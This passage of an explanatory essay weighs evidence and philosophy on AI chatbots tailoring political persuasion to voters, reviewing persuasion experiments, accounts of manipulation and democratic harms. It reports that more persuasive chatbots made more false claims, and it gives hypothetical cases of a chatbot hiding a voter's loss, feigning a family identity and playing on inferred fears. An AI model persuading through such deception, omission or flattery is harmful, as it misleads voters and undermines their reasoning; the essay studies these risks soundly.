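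The researchers randomly varied whether the system had information about the participant. It used this information in the three ways described earlier: in the prompt, through fine-tuning (further training, here on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment), and with a reward model (a second model that picks the most promising of several candidate replies). The only participant information in the prompts was the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. The other two methods also used nine items such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

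Across all methods and experiments, tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the chatbot's persuasive effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without tailoring shifted people's views by 8.5 points, so tailoring made the chatbot about 5 percent more persuasive.

The average combines eleven estimates, which range from −0.20 to +0.94. Profiles added almost nothing when models were only fine-tuned (+0.02). The highest estimates, +0.89 and +0.94, came from open models whose replies a reward model had selected. Profiles may be more useful for choosing among replies than for prompting, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure, and the interval for the highest one runs from 0.06 to 1.81.

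The main limitation is that the untailored chatbots could still adapt, because people tell a chatbot what bothers them over several turns. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds to a conversation, and the total value of adapting to a person could be larger. This limitation doesn't apply to single messages, where GPT-4 had no chance to learn about the reader from replies. Hackenburg and Margetts, and separately Argyle and colleagues, tested such messages and still found no benefit from profiles.

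Other changes to the chatbot made more difference:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, average of all methods | +0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to leading commercial models | +0.63 |
| Ten times as much computation in training (estimated) | +1.59 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | +2.32 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 |

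The last row is the most striking because Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Post-training also made small models more persuasive. Using a reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

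The +2.29 in the table is the difference between a prompt that emphasized facts and evidence and one that said only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also tested six other strategies. One of these, moral reframing, in which the model ties its case to the audience's core moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. This counts against the approach behind Matz and colleagues' climate speeches, at least when a chatbot uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such methods may work better when people use them.

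### Why facts persuade, and how accuracy suffers

To find out what the more persuasive chatbots had in common, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. "Every resident will get $60 a year back" is such a claim, while "this is a fair deal" is not. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

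Chatbots were more persuasive under prompts that led them to make more claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more agreement, so using a profile had about the same effect, on average, as adding one or two claims. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Claim density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested.

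This doesn't prove that the number of claims persuades people, because prompts that produce more facts may also produce clearer reasoning or a more confident tone. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Still, the pattern appeared whether the extra claims came from a prompt, a reward model or a newer version of GPT-4o, which makes a coincidence less likely.

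The more persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and 81 percent of claims overall scored above 50. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, its share of claims above 50 fell from 78 to 62 percent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

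A chatbot that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of good ones. False claims may also be more persuasive, because a chatbot can invent whatever suits its argument. The researchers tested this by telling one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Fine-tuning made models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, which is some further evidence that persuasion doesn't have to depend on false claims.

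Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, post-training and tailoring. The most persuasive conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. Nearly a third of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in a typical conversation.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

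A good human persuader might still do better by reading the other person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their opponents were leading LLMs, all instructed to persuade by providing information. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

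The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the LLMs moved them by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After about eight hours of this, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

The gap between the LLMs and the coached debaters finally closed when the researchers held the LLMs to about the debaters' length and speed. An LLM normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. If the LLMs had been winning through better insight into each person, they should have kept some of their advantage in short messages.

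Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the LLMs with humans across 49 groups of participants, defined by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The LLMs were significantly more persuasive in 45 of the groups, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. The same information-heavy approach therefore worked well in almost every group. The researchers didn't test messages designed for particular groups, so the results don't show that this approach was the best one for each.

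The human persuaders, who also included people with no training in debate, said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why making more claims works. One possibility they mention is that a chatbot making 37 claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, which complicates the case against tailoring. In the fuel-tax example, the chatbot could tell everyone about the flooded road, the hospital bus, the night bus and the rebate. The retiree would hear about her road and the renter about his $40, without the chatbot knowing anything about either person. Tailoring would add little here even if the two cared about completely different things, because the general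 argument already covers both.

The Levers study interprets its small gain from using profiles as evidence that people respond to messages in similar ways. But the gain could also be small because long conversations cover everyone's concerns anyway, even if people's responses differ a lot. In that case, tailoring would matter more in short formats, such as a text message or a 30-second ad. The best evidence on short messages comes from work with 200-word texts, which found no benefit from tailoring, but even 200 words can hold several arguments.

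Facts may also be better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. When they tested appeals for Save the Children, they had the LLM focus on what a donation would achieve. Participants gave part of a £1 bonus, and the LLM raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. That appeal was also the same for everyone, but its information was chosen to encourage donations.

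### Small gains and large electorates

People who worry about tailoring can accept all of these results and still argue that a small average gain matters when a campaign reaches millions of people. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that effects of this size can be important at scale. Coppock and colleagues make a similar point about advertising in general, because very small effects can decide a close election.

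The low cost of tailoring a chatbot's messages strengthens this reply. When Coppock and colleagues advised campaigns to think carefully before paying for targeted ads, each version of an ad took people time and money to produce. A campaign that already runs a chatbot and holds a voter file can add a profile to the prompt for almost nothing. It can combine tailoring with a well-informed argument, so even a gain of 0.43 points may be worth having.

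An average can also hide larger effects on a few people. If tailoring moved one person in ten by 4.3 points and nobody else, the average would still be 0.43 points. No study described here has identified such a group, although Hackenburg and Margetts' result for older readers is a reason to look for one.

Small effects can matter, but by the same reasoning the larger effect of the general argument matters more. Wisconsin's AI assistant got replies from a little over 10,000 voters. If every point of agreement gained were a point of the vote, which is a generous assumption, conversations as persuasive as the untailored ones in the Levers study would have been worth about 850 votes, and tailoring would have added 43. A campaign could gain about five times as much as it would from tailoring by telling its chatbot to use more facts, and it wouldn't need anyone's personal data.

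The effects also fade. In the Levers study, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the gain from tailoring faded at the same rate, about 0.06 points would remain.

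## The case that tailoring wrongs voters even when its effect is small

A man who reads a friend's diary to learn how to talk her into lending him money wrongs her even if she turns him down. Some philosophers think a campaign wrongs voters in a similar way when it studies them to find out what will move them. If they are right, tailoring wrongs voters even though the gain is only 0.43 points and may mostly fade within a year.

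Jongepier and Wieland argue that tailoring wrongs voters even when its effect is small, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They object to judging campaigns only by results, because a campaign that tried to manipulate millions and failed would then have done nothing wrong. They start instead from Kant's example of someone who borrows money and promises to repay it without intending to. The lender can't agree to what is really happening, because he doesn't know about it. Drawing on the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, Jongepier and Wieland conclude that people use others as a mere means when they don't care whether those others consent.

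On this view, a campaign that infers voters' personalities from their posts and writes ads to match can wrong them whether or not the ads work. Even real consent may not excuse this. Jongepier and Wieland imagine a company, Oxbridge Analytica, that profiles people's moral principles to get a fascist elected. One user, Frank, thinks it over and consents. The company still uses him as a mere means, because it doesn't care whether he consented.

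The argument applies even to campaigns that persuade no one, but it may also imply that ordinary campaigning wrongs voters. A campaign that puts up a poster doesn't ask passers-by for consent either, and few people would say it wrongs them. For the argument to work, something about tailoring must make consent necessary. It could be that tailoring uses personal data, or that it is a kind of manipulation.

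El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from how someone influenced them. They hold that manipulation, unlike rational persuasion, causes process harm. A message must have some effect to cause process harm, since a text that a voter deletes unread can't damage her reasoning, but it doesn't have to change how much she agrees with a policy. A voter who already supported a fuel tax might come away supporting it for a bad reason.

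### What makes influence manipulative

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion leaves them no reasonable alternative. Philosophers usually treat manipulation as distinct from both, but disagree about what it consists of.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which gives the account of manipulation that researchers most often apply to technology, defines it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In the paper's examples, showing visitors to a health website an ad with a doctor's contact details is probably harmless, but it is manipulative to show an ad for a psychiatrist to people the advertiser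 suspects of being depressed, only at the hours when they probably feel worst.

People call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they are obvious to the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) treats this as a serious obstacle for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are mostly failed attempts at covert influence, and that people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide.

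*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that LLMs also make it unclear what has to be hidden for a text to count as manipulative. If concealing how the text came about is enough, every unlabelled AI text is manipulative, including an accurate bus timetable. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) instead describes manipulation as covertly pursuing a goal that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By that standard, a chatbot that openly campaigns for the fuel tax could keep its profile of the user secret without being manipulative.

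Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of certain standards: beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago does this when he fills Othello with unfounded suspicion. This account explains why a guilt trip can be manipulative even when everyone can see it happening. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The second option is hard to apply to an LLM, which may not have opinions in the relevant sense.

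On other accounts, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. If this is read strictly, almost nothing a chatbot writes counts as manipulation, because the user has to read and understand it. A looser reading would count every influence that isn't a rational argument, including dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo avoids this problem by arguing that manipulators use their targets' reasoning instead of bypassing it, and arrange matters so that it misleads them.

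Finally, manipulation can be pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor might pressure a patient to take a drug by letting her see that he will be upset if she refuses, which gives her no new medical reason to take it. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. A campaign chatbot has little to threaten a voter with, but it could nag her or tell her that her neighbors would disapprove.

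In 2025 Noggle tried to define manipulation so that it covers both trickery and pressure, by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. He argues that someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, doubts that any definition will work and thinks influences can only be more or less like the clear cases of manipulation.

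El-Sayed and colleagues chose a definition of manipulation that developers could use. They call an LLM's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to undermine their decision-making. The influence need not be hidden, and the LLM need not intend anything. When they ranked six persuasive mechanisms by risk of harm, they put deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering at the top and personalization at the bottom, but they warn that personalization can make the more harmful mechanisms work better.

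### How true statements can damage epistemic autonomy

Epistemic autonomy, or thinking for oneself, is one part of personal autonomy. Susser and colleagues describe autonomy as requiring both the competence to think through a choice and the ability to recognize one's reasons as one's own. A lie interferes with both, because it gives people false information to reason with and a motive that someone else made up.

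Omissions can do the same. When the chatbot in the fuel-tax example leaves out the retiree's $60 loss, everything it tells her can be true and her reasoning sound, but the campaign has decided which facts she reasons about. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and say it draws attention away from facts that may matter more.

They also describe an innocent case, in which someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The retiree's case is worse because the chatbot could work out her loss from the profile it used to write the message.

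A tailored message can omit, for each reader, the fact most likely to change that reader's mind. A one-sided leaflet that goes to everyone omits the same facts for everyone, so some readers will notice the gap and others won't care about it. Neighbors could discover that their tailored messages omit different facts, but only if they think to compare them.

A campaign can't include everything in a message, but it doesn't have to leave out the fact that the reader would most want to know. Omitting that fact isn't harmless just because some omissions are unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

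Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation reduces autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets and count on them to make it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. Those who think manipulation does reduce autonomy answer that people with false beliefs are less able to achieve their own aims, which is a loss of autonomy in a reasonable sense of the word.

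How much the retiree loses depends largely on whether she can easily find the missing fact. She has lost very little if she multiplies 1,200 litres by 10 cents herself, but she may have lost a good deal if she relies on the chatbot to do the sums. The persuasion experiments can't settle this because they mostly measured how far people's opinions moved, not how well they understood the question afterwards.

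### Four test cases

The table applies the four accounts to things a chatbot might do while arguing for the fuel tax. The philosophers don't discuss this example, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, emotions or attention | Bypassing reason | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads with the hospital bus because the retiree needs it | Probably acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
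| Leaves out her $60 loss | Manipulative if she can't easily detect the choice | Manipulative if the loss matters to her | Acceptable if taken strictly | Acceptable |
| Claims to come from a farming family | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative only on a loose reading | Acceptable |
| Plays on a fear inferred from her browsing | Manipulative if she can't tell | Manipulative if it exaggerates the danger | Manipulative only on a loose reading | Depends on how hard it pushes |

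Choosing an argument relevant to the listener is the easiest kind of tailoring to defend. El-Sayed and colleagues even say that fitting rational arguments to the listener can be a speaker's responsibility. Someone promoting train travel might tell one person about speed and another about carbon emissions. Susser and colleagues are warier of personalization, because companies use it to justify collecting so much data. Still, the retiree's need for a bus to the hospital isn't a weakness in her decision-making. The bus is an equally good reason whether the campaign learned of her need by asking her or by buying her browsing history, although buying the history may wrong her in other ways.

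The accounts differ on whether the omission is wrong. If the retiree would happily pay $60 a year for the bus, leaving out the figure changes little. If the figure would have turned her against the tax, the message works only because it directs her attention elsewhere. The message would then be wrong on Noggle's account, and also on Renzo's, provided the campaign meant to mislead her. A strict version of the bypassing account gives no grounds for objecting, since she reasons normally throughout, and that is a good reason to doubt the strict version.

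Feigned identity is the form of tailoring that people come closest to agreeing is wrong. An LLM has no family, so its claim to come from a farming family is a lie, and El-Sayed and colleagues put misrepresentation of identity in their highest-risk category. Milder forms are harder to judge. They list mimicry and appeals to shared interests separately, as ways to build trust, and rate the risk as intermediate. A chatbot that uses rural turns of phrase makes no false statement, though it may suggest something false. According to NPR, companies already train texting bots to sound like particular candidates. Whether this deceives voters depends on whether they realize they are texting with software.

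The accounts differ most clearly in the fear case. Suppose the retiree has been reading about hospital closures, and the chatbot infers that she is afraid of being cut off in an emergency. It tells her that an ambulance might not get through the next time the road floods. If that is true, her fear fits the situation, and Noggle's account gives little reason to object to the message. On the hidden-influence account, the message might still be objectionable because the campaign looked for a vulnerability and used it without her knowledge.

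Suppose the chatbot admits that it brought up ambulances because of her browsing history, but greatly exaggerates the danger. Disclosing the profiling removes most of the objection to hidden influence, but her fear is still unwarranted, which is what makes the tailoring wrong on the other account.

There is some evidence that this tactic works. Jongepier and Wieland describe an experiment by Zarouali and colleagues in which introverts responded more strongly to political ads warning that the country's safety was at stake, and extraverts to ads saying the country was safer than ever. The researchers inferred who was introverted from what people wrote online. But introversion isn't a specific fear, so the experiment tested something milder than the ambulance message.

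### Canvassers and orators have always adapted to their audience

*Political microtargeting* notes that campaigns traditionally divided up voters and adapted messages to them through canvassing and phone calls. A good canvasser who sees a wheelchair ramp talks about health care. Few people would say she has wronged the voter, and many would think less of her if she recited the same speech at every house. It is hard to see why a chatbot would wrong the voter by doing the same thing.

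Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, makes a related argument about consumer advertising. He is unpersuaded by the main reasons for thinking that personalized ads threaten autonomy more than generic ones, and concludes that the two should be treated alike. Generic ads can also lie or stir up fear, so on this view critics should object to lies and fearmongering wherever they occur, rather than to tailoring.

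This objection is strong, and it succeeds against the view that tailoring is wrong in itself. People who reply to it argue that a chatbot differs from a canvasser in some way that matters.

Hiding the profile from the voter is a fault of how campaigns use data, with or without a chatbot. Someone who gets a text doesn't know what the sender has on file, whereas the person at the door can see that the canvasser has noticed the ramp. But a volunteer canvassing from a party's voter file also knows things the voter hasn't told her. A campaign could end the secrecy by showing people their profiles.

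Critics also point to unequal knowledge. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance constantly exposes people's weaknesses, including ones they may not know they have. They cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target ads at teenagers. A canvasser who talks to someone for five minutes can't learn nearly as much. But such knowledge matters here mainly because it gives power, and the experiments suggest that a profile adds little to a chatbot's power to persuade. This weakens the claim that voters are helpless, though it doesn't answer Jongepier and Wieland, who object to the attempt itself.

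Chatbots also differ from canvassers in scale. NPR describes bots that hold thousands of conversations at once. El-Sayed and colleagues add that nobody can review so many conversations, so a manipulative pattern could spread before anyone noticed it. A skeptic can rightly say that, where individuals are concerned, scale only multiplies whatever was already wrong. But some harms arise only when many people receive such messages. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are all stronger when they concern the structure of society than when they concern dealings between two parties.

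Finally, a chatbot isn't an accountable speaker, unlike a canvasser, who can feel ashamed, refuse to repeat a lie, or meet the voter again at the supermarket. Jongepier and Klenk write that people manipulated by another person usually know whom to blame, while people manipulated online often feel confused or powerless. An LLM told only to persuade may also find manipulative tactics that nobody at the campaign chose.

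One can hold a campaign responsible for its chatbot just as for its leaflets. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which software is manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation, even if they never intended any. Unlike a doorstep conversation, a chatbot can also leave a complete record of what it said, though the record helps only if someone outside the campaign can read it.

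Each of these differences makes it easier for a campaign to do things that would also be wrong for a canvasser, and harder for voters to find out, but none makes tailoring wrong in every case. The comparison with canvassers seems to support no stronger conclusion, so the next question is what happens when a whole electorate receives such messages.

### Harms to voters together

A campaign could promise commuters that it will abolish the fuel tax and promise environmentalists that it will raise it. In *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process*, Saunders (2020) uses a distinction from the political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward to explain what would be wrong with this. Winning an election gives a party a mandate to rule, but it gives a mandate for a specific policy only if the party told everyone about that policy. A party that won by making incompatible promises could take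 office, but it couldn't claim that voters had endorsed either promise. The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks the mandate to rule may be undermined too if many people voted on that issue alone.

The theory is persuasive, but the harm is supported mostly by argument rather than by documented cases. Goodin and Saward say that candidates in the days of whistle-stop train tours could tell different crowds different things without anyone noticing. Saunders shows that targeted online ads make this possible again, but gives no example of a campaign that used them to make contradictory promises. Chatbots could also make such promises by accident, since an LLM that tailors its answers to please thousands of people might commit a candidate to positions that nobody at the campaign has checked against each other.

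There is better evidence that opponents and journalists miss what campaigns tell voters. Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, wrote that it put about 98 percent of its advertising money into digital communication. He said that not one news report covered how it spent this money, while a few posters got plenty of attention. Journalists can't fact-check messages they never see, and opponents can't answer them. This matters more for chatbots because the more persuasive ones also tend to make more false claims, as the Levers study found.

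Secrecy may also change what campaigns talk about. Saunders quotes a London School of Economics report, which cites American research showing that candidates are more likely to use divisive issues when the forum isn't public.

Saunders imagines a "Democracy 2.0" in which honest, equally funded parties inform each citizen privately, and he concludes that it would still be a democracy, even without public debate. Public debate is valuable because real parties are neither equally funded nor always honest, and debate helps to expose this. In 2018 Facebook promised to make political ads more transparent, which Saunders welcomes. But a private conversation with a chatbot is harder to publish than an ad, because the text differs for every voter and includes what the voter said.

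Stereotyping can harm groups even when no message is false. If a campaign writes to rural retirees only about roads and hospitals, those who care about the climate never hear its case on that. Hackenburg and Margetts suspected GPT-4 of treating members of a group as alike in this way, but their experiment didn't establish it. The London School of Economics report adds the well-known point that campaigns concentrate on voters they consider worth persuading. It describes a risk of lasting damage, because people who rarely vote may drift further from politics if nobody contacts them.

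Inferring people's beliefs also raises a privacy problem. *Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics* (2019) points out that the secret ballot exists partly because people need privacy to choose freely. The vote itself stays secret, but an LLM that guesses someone's party from comments about other subjects, as GPT-4o often could in Lee and colleagues' tests, gets around some of that protection. These sources offer no direct evidence for the further claim that people will choose less freely once they know campaigns can do this. A wrong guess can also be unwelcome if a campaign stores it and acts on it for years.

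Tailoring may also favor whoever has the most data. Simchon and colleagues note that anyone can now write targeted ads with an LLM, but they expect the benefits to go to those best placed to deliver the ads to large populations. Saunders worries that this will turn wealth into political power, though he says media owners such as Rupert Murdoch had such power long before. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that people on both the right and the left fear that particular models will give the other side undue influence.

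Some parties have more data and money than others, but the electoral advantage they get from tailoring is still an inference, and the experiments suggest it is small. Limiting the use of personal data would protect privacy, but it would do little to reduce the advantage of a party that can afford better models and reach more people.

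## The case that tailoring can help voters

The chatbot in the fuel-tax example used the retired woman's profile to hide her $60 loss, but it could have used it to calculate the loss and tell her. A leaflet for the whole country can't include her individual figure. On this view, tailoring is good when it gives voters the information they would look for themselves if they had the time.

### Voters' limited time

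One vote almost never decides an election, so most people sensibly spend little time studying policy. A full guide to a fuel tax would have to cover farmers, commuters, renters, haulage firms and bus passengers, and a voter who gives it five minutes may never reach the paragraph about people like her. A tailored answer can start with that paragraph, use her first language, and explain what a rebate is if she doesn't know.

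In 2018, the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and his colleagues made a similar case for microtargeting, though they also listed its dangers. They thought it could match campaigns more closely to what voters care about and draw more people into politics.

Voting advice tools already tailor information in a way few people object to. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, asks users whether they agree with 38 short policy statements and then shows how closely each party matches their answers. Two neighbors can get quite different results, but both chose to see how they match the parties and supplied their own profiles for that purpose. The tool also compares both with the same published party positions. A chatbot could do the same in conversation and let people ask follow-up questions.

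This argument doesn't depend on tailoring being persuasive, since a voter can get a very useful answer without changing her opinion. One weakness is that people don't vote only on their own interests. A renter who hears only about his $40 gain may never learn how the tax affects farming districts, so a good chatbot would have to mention effects on other people too.

### Correcting false beliefs

The best evidence that tailored messages can help people comes from experiments on factual beliefs, where researchers can check whether people end up closer to the truth. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation,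 then saw three other people's answers and could revise their own. For some participants, a bot built on GPT-4o-mini replaced one of those three people.

The researchers told the bot whether the statement was true. A statistical model used each participant's demographics and personality to predict which news outlets and what style of argument that person would prefer. The bot then drew on more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets on the left, right and center to write an answer that matched those preferences. A person who trusts only conservative outlets could therefore get accurate information from a conservative outlet.

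Beliefs moved toward the truth by an average of 0.35 points in groups with a bot and 0.10 points in groups without one. When participants chose whose answers to see in later rounds, those with a bot also picked people with more accurate beliefs. But Proma and colleagues didn't vary the tailoring. Their bot was always right and the person it replaced might have been wrong, so an accurate bot that gave everyone the same answer might have done just as well.

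Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often know a lot about their theory and may each rely on different evidence. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, but that doesn't help someone puzzled by the lack of stars in the photographs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier debunking attempts had failed because they argued against a theory in general and ignored each believer's reasons.

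"Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI" reports two studies of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo was given their answers and told to change their minds. After three rounds of conversation, belief on a 0–100 scale had fallen by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The first study followed people for two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the chatbot as true.

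The control group talked with the AI about unrelated topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The experiment therefore shows that tailored counterarguments work, but not how much of their effect comes from the tailoring.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later looked for the reason by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. In the first, the usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them, belief fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons had about 79 percent of the full conversation's effect.

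Facts and reasoning were clearly necessary, but a long conversation was not. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six points or more, so some of the other features may have had small effects. No version gave everyone the same message, so Costello and colleagues still couldn't say whether facts chosen for one believer work better than the best single set of facts given to everyone.

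*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with AI made people believe misinformation less but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

### Tailored conversations compared with plain text

Three sets of experiments come closer to testing tailoring, because they compare a chatbot with a text that is the same for everyone. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some participants talked with a chatbot about their theory and others read a list of 15 facts with sources.

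After the Trump shooting, the chatbot lowered people's belief in their own theories by 5.6 points more than the list did, and after the Kirk killing by 6.5 points more. The list did barely better than a chat about cats and dogs. This is the most encouraging result for tailoring, but the chatbot was also trying to persuade people, while the list only informed them. Someone can also check a list before people read it, whereas the chatbot wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

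*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) also found an early advantage for personalized conversations over a generic textbook passage, this time in correcting myths about education. The advantage was still there after ten days but probably does not last much longer.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments from the German research institute ZEW in which GPT-4o tried to move Americans toward the midpoint of a seven-point opinion scale. The first, with 811 participants, dealt with US support for Ukraine. The chatbot's only information about each person was their starting opinion, and it had one set of arguments for people on the left and another for people on the right. On immigration, the chatbot did no better than plain text.

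Participants ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the midpoint than a control group, and the effect was still significant a month later. The paper's abstract calls this a 20-percentage-point drop in polarization, which makes it sound larger than it was, since the vast majority of people in both groups didn't change their answer. The control chatbot was also instructed to make people feel validated and to keep them from changing their minds, which may have widened the gap. No group talked to a persuasive chatbot that didn't know their opinion, so we can't tell from this experiment what tailoring contributed.

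The second experiment compared a chatbot with human persuaders and with a page listing the same arguments, five for immigration and five against. Walter found no significant difference among the three, though the page produced the largest shift toward the midpoint. People enjoyed the chatbot more and felt it dealt better with their individual concerns. Neither feeling reliably predicted a change of opinion, but learning something new and trusting the source did.

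Tailoring may help more when people start with different questions. Each conspiracy believer had their own theory, which a general list of facts could easily fail to address. In the immigration experiment, everyone was considering the same proposal, so ten arguments could cover most of what they cared about. This explanation fits the results, but in all three cases the chatbot and the text also differed in ways other than tailoring.

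### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Most political questions have no correct answer that researchers can check opinions against. *DeliberationBench*, published in March 2026, uses deliberative polls as a standard instead. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their opinions before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

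Most voters don't have the time to get something close to that. If talking with a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some reason to think the chatbot helps people reach the views they would form with more thought. People can accept this standard even if they disagree about which policies are right.

The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six leading LLMs, either about proposals or about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls. The LLMs acted as discussion partners and were not told to persuade. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, both on US policy (P = 0.02) and on how AI chatbots should behave (P = 0.01). This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

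However, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, while the conversations didn't narrow it at all. This may be because LLMs tell users what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The standard has other limits. An LLM could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll for worse reasons, and could sometimes be right to move them in the other direction. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and a poll from 2019 may no longer reflect what informed people would think. *DeliberationBench* therefore advises against training models to match the polls. The study didn't vary tailoring, but researchers could repeat it with and without user profiles to see which brings people closer to the results of deliberation.

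### The operator picks the goal

The main objection to this view is that tailoring helped people in these experiments because researchers had chosen a helpful goal. Even the helpfulness of the goal is debatable in Walter's case. The midpoint of his Ukraine scale was to keep US support at its current level, which is a political position, and someone who thinks that policy is a disaster has no reason to welcome a chatbot that promotes it.

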